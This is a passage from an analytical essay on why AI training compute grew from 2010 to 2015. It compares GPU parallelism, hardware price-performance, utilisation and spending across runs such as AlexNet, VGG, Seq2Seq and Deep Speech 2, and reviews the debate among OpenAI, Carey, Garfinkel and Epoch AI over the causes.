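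At Stanford, Coates and colleagues, including Andrew Ng from the Google project, showed that three machines with four GTX 680 cards each could train a billion-parameter network in a couple of days. They used model parallelism and linked the machines with InfiniBand, which is much faster than ordinary Ethernet. Their version of Google's network had 1.8 billion parameters, and its best neuron detected faces with 88% accuracy, compared with 82% for Google's on a similar test. With 16 machines, they could train an 11-billion-parameter network in about three days, though it recognized faces slightly less well.

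Neither team published its costs. According to The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), which cites *Wired*, Google's equipment cost about $1 million and Stanford's about $20,000. The article gives the $20,000 figure for the 16-machine system, which can't be right, because the 64 cards alone would have cost almost $32,000 at $499 each. The figure is plausible for the three-machine system.

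Taken at face value, the reported figures imply that the GPU machines did a similar job with equipment that cost a fiftieth as much. Better price-performance explains only part of that difference. A typical server core of the time could perform about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so Google's 16,000 cores had a peak of roughly 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, nearly nine times that of the twelve GPUs. At the reported prices, the GPU system therefore offered about six times as much peak speed per dollar. The rest of the fiftyfold difference must have come from higher utilisation, fewer operations or both.

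A sixfold gain is about 2.5 doublings. For a laboratory that switched from CPUs to GPUs between 2010 and 2015, these would add to the two doublings from better GPUs, and cheaper hardware would account for about 45% of the doublings in a thousandfold growth in compute. But this calculation depends on two rounded prices from the press, and many laboratories did not switch in those years.

Newer cards did not always run programs faster. On the GTX 680, the three main matrix operations in Coates and colleagues' program ran at 23% to 29% of the card's peak. An overclocked GTX 580, which had roughly half the peak speed and the same launch price, ran all three faster. For this program, the GTX 680's lower utilisation cancelled out its entire advantage in peak FLOP/s per dollar.

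### Translation and speech

By 2014, researchers were dividing other kinds of network among GPUs too. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained Google's Seq2Seq translation model on a machine with eight GPUs. Four GPUs each ran one of the model's four layers and passed on outputs as soon as they were computed. The other four shared the final step, which scores 80,000 possible French words. Speed rose from 1,700 words a second on one GPU to 6,300 on eight, a factor of 3.7. Training took about ten days instead of the more than a month it would have taken on one GPU.

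Sutskever and colleagues reported speed in words per second, which can be converted to FLOP/s using the design of the network. Of its 384 million parameters, 240 million are word embeddings, which the program looks up without arithmetic. Each English word passes through 32 million of the remaining parameters and each French word through 112 million. Training therefore takes about 4.5 × 10⁸ FLOP per word on average, and 6,300 words a second is 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If the GPUs were K20s, as OpenAI assumed, utilisation was about 22% on one GPU and 10% on eight.

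The whole run then comes to about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a third of either of OpenAI's two estimates, which agreed with each other but were both too high. OpenAI's operation count appears to include the embeddings, and its GPU-time estimate assumes 33% utilisation. OpenAI also made an arithmetic error, since the factors it lists for the operation count multiply to 1.1 × 10¹⁹, not 7.3 × 10¹⁸. The figure in Epoch AI's database, 5.6 × 10¹⁹, is five times the correct product, so Epoch AI may have counted all five networks that Sutskever and colleagues combined for their best result.

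Baidu's speech recognizer made much better use of its chips. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, trained it with data parallelism on Titan X cards. Eight cards sustained 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and sixteen sustained about 5 × 10¹³. Both are roughly 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s per card, or about half of peak, so doubling the number of cards barely reduced utilisation.

Much of this came from the software that combines the gradients. In Amodei and colleagues' version, the GPUs form a ring. Each GPU adds its own contribution to pieces of the gradient and passes them to its neighbor, until every GPU has the total. On sixteen GPUs, this step took six hours per pass through the data with a standard library and 23 minutes with theirs, which made training as a whole 2.5 times as fast. With the standard library, utilisation would have been closer to 20% than 50%.

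The remaining limit was batch size. In tests, each doubling of the number of GPUs halved the time for one pass through the data but also doubled the batch size. For actual training they stayed with 8 or 16 GPUs and batches of 512 or 1,024, which gave the best results. OpenAI describes the same limit across the field. Most of the large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and those from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Beyond that, data parallelism brought diminishing returns.

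Utilisation probably contributed little to the growth in training compute. AlexNet's operation count implies that its GPUs ran at about 31% of peak in 2012, and Deep Speech 2 reached about 50% in 2015. That is a 1.6-fold improvement, or 0.7 doublings out of the ten in a thousandfold increase. The gain across the whole field may have been smaller, since Seq2Seq reached only about 10% in 2014.

Adding chips could contribute far more, but it did not make computation cheaper. Krizhevsky's eight GPUs used 28% more GPU time than one GPU for the same training, and Seq2Seq's eight used more than twice as much. But researchers got their results sooner. Training that took Amodei and colleagues three to six weeks on one GPU took three to five days on multiple GPUs. Adding chips also made larger budgets practical. If a card costs $1,000 and lasts two years, a two-week run on one card can use up only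 $19 of its price, however much money the laboratory has. Two weeks on 16 cards can use up about $300, and on 100 cards about $1,900.

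## How much more was spent, and why

Training compute grew by about 0.60 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and cheaper hardware accounted for 0.12 of that. The remaining 0.48 came from greater spending and any improvement in utilisation, which together multiplied compute by about 250 over five years.

The estimate that spending grew 250-fold is much less certain than hardware's 20% share of the growth in compute. If compute doubled every 8.5 months, the slow end of Sevilla and colleagues' interval, spending grew about 33-fold in five years. If compute doubled every 3.9 months, the fast end, spending grew nearly 11,000-fold. Hardware's share stays between 11% and 35% across that interval, even if the doubling time of price-performance can also be anything from two to three years. The share reaches 35% only if compute grew at the slow end of its interval and price-performance doubled every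 two years.

### Pricing each model

Cottier estimated what each model cost to train, assuming a two-year hardware lifetime and 35% utilisation in every case, and fitted a trend to the costs. One version of the estimate uses the price-performance on the trend line for all GPUs when the model came out. The other uses the price and speed of the GPUs the model was trained on. The table gives the results for models published between 2009 and August 2015.

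| Source of price-performance | Models | Growth in training cost, OOMs a year (90% interval) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line for all GPUs | 23 | 0.55 (0.34 to 0.75) | 560-fold |
| GPUs that trained the model | 9 | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) | 16,000-fold |

The estimate from the trend line repeats the same subtraction in a different order, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. Dividing every model's compute by a number that rises 0.12 OOMs a year lowers the growth rate by 0.12 OOMs a year. Adding that 0.12 back gives 0.67 OOMs a year, a doubling every 5.4 months, which is almost the same rate that Sevilla and colleagues found in much the same data.

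The estimate from actual GPUs adds new information about prices, but it uses only nine models, so Cottier gives it much less weight. The gap between the two estimates probably comes more from the choice of models than from the prices. Cottier found that the two methods give the same growth rate when applied to the same 48 models over the whole period to 2022. A complete switch from gaming cards to data-center cards over five years would add only about 0.08 OOMs a year, far less than the 0.29 gap in the table.

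Cottier thinks any single cost estimate could be five times too high or too low. Electricity and networking, which the estimates leave out, might each add about 20%. The main concern for the growth rate is still the fixed 35% utilisation, which makes any gain from better software look like extra spending.

### Three training runs compared

AlexNet is a convenient starting point for comparing individual runs because its hardware, training time and operation count are all known. Two years later, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) described VGG, a set of much deeper image classifiers named after the Oxford research group that developed them. Each network took two to three weeks to train on four Titan Black cards, depending on its design.

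The largest VGG network has 19 layers, whose dimensions imply 19.6 billion multiply-adds per image. Training took 370,000 steps of 256 images each, so the total is 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's database. The database also lists the 16-layer version at 1.2 × 10¹⁹, which must be too high, because that network does less arithmetic per image and trained for the same number of steps. Counting its operations gives 8.8 × 10¹⁸. The higher figure probably comes from GPU time, since four Titan Blacks running for three weeks at a third of their peak would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

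The third case is Baidu's Deep Speech 2, whose compute OpenAI estimates from sixteen Titan X cards running for five days at half their peak speed. The table uses the longest reported training times for AlexNet and VGG, a two-year hardware lifetime, and rounded prices of $500 for a GTX 580 and $1,000 for either Titan.

| | AlexNet (2012) | VGG, 19 layers (2014) | Deep Speech 2 (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
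| Cards | 2 GTX 580 | 4 Titan Black | 16 Titan X |
| Peak FLOP/s per card | 1.58 × 10¹² | 5.1 × 10¹² | 6.0 × 10¹² |
| Training time | 6 days | 21 days | 5 days |
| Utilisation | 29% | 30% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training cost | $8 | $115 | $110 |

Dividing the later columns by the first gives the growth in each factor.

| Growth since AlexNet | VGG | Deep Speech 2 |
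|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 24 | 44 |
| Number of cards | 2 | 8 |
| Speed per card | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Training time | 3.5 | 0.83 |
| Utilisation | 1.05 | 1.74 |
| Training cost | 14 | 13.3 |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Oxford's VGG got most of its extra compute over AlexNet by using faster cards for longer, while Baidu's Deep Speech 2 used many more cards for slightly less time than AlexNet had taken. The two runs cost almost the same, because VGG took 84 card-days, Deep Speech 2 took 80, and the cards were about the same price. Baidu got nearly twice as much compute for its money, mainly because its software kept the cards busier.

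On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware accounts for 15% of the growth in training compute from AlexNet to VGG and 17% of the growth from AlexNet to Deep Speech 2. Greater spending accounts for 83% and 68%, respectively. Utilisation accounts for the rest, which is almost nothing for VGG but 15% for Deep Speech 2. If Cottier's assumption of 35% utilisation replaced the actual figures, Deep Speech 2 would appear to have cost 23 times as much as AlexNet instead of 13 times.

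With the shorter training times, five days for AlexNet and two weeks for VGG, training cost rises 11-fold and utilisation 1.3-fold, but hardware's share is still 15%. The choice of card matters more. The GTX 780 Ti cost $699 and had almost the same peak speed as the Titan Black, but half the memory. If Oxford had trained on that card, hardware's share would have been about 26%. AlexNet's prices are also slightly uncertain, because its cards had 3 GB of memory and presumably cost more than the standard 1.5 GB version.

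The costs above differ from what a laboratory had to pay up front for the cards, which was about $1,000 for AlexNet, $4,000 for VGG and $16,000 for Deep Speech 2. The costs above also leave out all the other training runs. Simonyan and Zisserman compared six network designs, which at two to three weeks each would have taken one four-card machine 12 to 18 weeks. They also started the deeper networks from layers of a shallower one they had already trained, so even the final network depended on an earlier run.

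### Why laboratories could spend more

Spending could grow so fast partly because it started so low. On Cottier's trend line, a typical notable model used up about 2 cents' worth of hardware in mid-2009. The line rises to about 4 cents at the start of 2010 and $13 at the start of 2015. Epoch AI's database has compute estimates for five notable models from 2010. At the GTX 580's price and 35% utilisation, four of them would have cost about 2 cents or less, and the fifth, a language model from Johns Hopkins University, would have cost 77 cents.

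Spending can grow from such a low base without anyone buying anything. Two GTX 580s use up 4 cents of their purchase price in about 42 minutes and nearly $10, about 250 times as much, in a week. A researcher who already owned the cards could therefore have produced five years' worth of "spending growth" by running a program for a week instead of less than an hour.

This no longer worked for the largest models. Training AlphaGo Fan on GTX 980s would have cost about $2,000 at the card's launch price and 35% utilisation, still a small sum, but it would have taken 2,700 card-days. To finish in a month, DeepMind would have needed about 90 cards, which would have cost about $50,000 to buy.

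The low starting point fits Epoch AI's tentative idea that frontier growth was fast because of a compute overhang and slowed once developers had used it up. The 80% interval for the date of the slowdown runs from October 2016 to August 2019, and including the largest AlphaGo models changes the estimated growth rates.

There is some direct evidence of unused capacity. The thousand machines that Google used for its YouTube experiment had a peak of about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At the 17% utilisation that OpenAI assumes for CPUs, they could have performed 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in three days, more than VGG needed two years after AlexNet. But Epoch AI's database puts the actual run at only 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than 1% of what the machines could have done at their peak. If that estimate is roughly right, researchers needed programs that could use the hardware as well as the hardware itself.

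For VGG, such a program let four cards train a network 3.75 times as fast as one, which cut an eleven-week run to three weeks. At the speed Baidu achieved, a run of 10²² FLOP, the size at which the overhang supposedly ended, would take nearly 1,300 Titan X cards a month. The cards alone would cost about $1.3 million.

### Why they wanted to

Spare capacity allowed compute to grow quickly, but researchers also needed a reason to use it. AlexNet's developers had expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets to be enough to improve their results. VGG used essentially the same ImageNet data as AlexNet, and its training processed about 12% fewer images in total. Its training took more operations only because its network did 26 times as much arithmetic per image.

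Simonyan and Zisserman found that the error rate fell as they added layers, from 11 up to 19, where it levelled off. To test whether depth itself mattered, they replaced each pair of 3 × 3 filter layers with a single 5 × 5 filter layer, which covers the same area of the image. The shallower network's error rate was 7% higher. Their entries took first place in localization and second place in classification in the 2014 ImageNet contest. Results like these gave other groups a reason to try larger networks.

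But networks could also improve without more compute. GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry in the classification contest, used about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP according to Epoch AI, a seventh as much as the largest VGG network. It saved computation by shrinking the image more quickly in the early layers. VGG did better when each team could use only one network, so its additional compute may have improved its accuracy somewhat, but comparing two different designs can't show how much.

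Companies also became more involved in developing notable models. None of the ten notable models from 2010 and 2011 in Epoch AI's database came from a company. In 2015, companies took part in 7 of 11, including the six that used the most compute. The largest model from universities alone that year, by researchers at Maryland and Rutgers, used 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about as much as AlexNet had used three years earlier.

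A university trained VGG for about $115, so companies were not the only ones that could afford larger runs. But companies could probably more easily provide what the cost estimates omit: engineers to write parallel software, machines for failed experiments, and enough cards to get results quickly. Companies also had products, such as translation and speech recognition, that better models could improve. These explanations can't be separated using the database, which also lists only models that became notable and so may miss large university projects that attracted little attention.

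### The debate over causes

OpenAI gave some credit to better price-performance, but considered it less important than parallelism and the willingness to pay for it. Its rough figures support that order. Between 2012–2014 and 2014–2016, the total compute of large runs rose about a hundredfold. At the logarithmic midpoints of OpenAI's ranges, the number of GPUs grew 11-fold and the speed of each GPU fivefold, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for longer runs and higher utilisation. On a logarithmic scale, more GPUs account for about half of the growth and faster GPUs for about a third.

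Progress in chip design explains only part of the fivefold rise in speed. At the rate Epoch AI found for graphics cards, speed would have risen only about 1.8-fold in two years. Laboratories must also have moved from older or cheaper cards to faster ones, and to the extent that the faster cards cost more, the gain came from greater spending.

Carey agreed that higher spending caused most of the growth and argued that the growth therefore couldn't last. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. At Carey's estimated rate of cost growth, the largest experiment would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, in five to six years. Even hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper would postpone the limit by only three to four years.

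Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that if compute had grown faster than people realized, then past progress had taken more compute than they thought, and each increase had achieved less than they thought. OpenAI had presented the growth as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems, but in other fields, such as drug development, people usually take rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign.

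That argument is about what the growth implies for later progress and doesn't dispute OpenAI's account of the causes. It is also weaker for 2010–2015 than for later years. Diminishing returns discourage spending when the next increase is expensive, but going from AlexNet to VGG raised the hardware cost of the final run by only about $107, which even a modest gain in accuracy could justify.

Carey's warning about extrapolation has held up better than the trend. *AI and Compute* (2022), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, assumed that the doubling every 3.4 months had continued more or less uninterrupted. According to Cottier, its projections imply that the most expensive training run of 2021 cost $450 million. Cottier was 70% confident that the actual cost was less than a tenth of that.

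In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that better price-performance had "centrally contributed" to recent progress in AI by allowing much larger training runs. A year later, Epoch AI wrote that advances in hardware performance had played a "modest role" and that investment had led to larger clusters. The estimates had hardly changed in between. "Modest" better describes hardware's share of the growth, although "central" could still be fair if falling prices also persuaded laboratories to spend more.

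### How the mix changed after 2018

For later years, Epoch AI has data on 63 frontier models, enough to fit a separate trend to each physical factor. The table compares those trends with the average yearly growth between the three early runs.

| Growth per year | AlexNet to VGG | AlexNet to Deep Speech 2 | Frontier models since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Speed per chip | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
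| Training time | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Utilisation | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Using more chips contributed the most to the growth in training compute after 2018, but no consistent ranking of factors holds for the early runs. When runs used only a few GPUs, Oxford could multiply its compute by training for three weeks, and Baidu could do so by filling a few machines with GPUs.

The speeds in the last column are not quite comparable with the others because Epoch AI used the peak speed for whichever number format each model trained in. The early figures are all for 32-bit arithmetic, while some of the later growth comes from 16-bit arithmetic. There is less sign of a change in dollar costs. Cottier found that training costs rose by 0.44 OOMs a year from September 2015 to 2022 (90% interval 0.27 to 0.61), slightly slower than the 0.55 for the earlier years, but the intervals overlap almost entirely.
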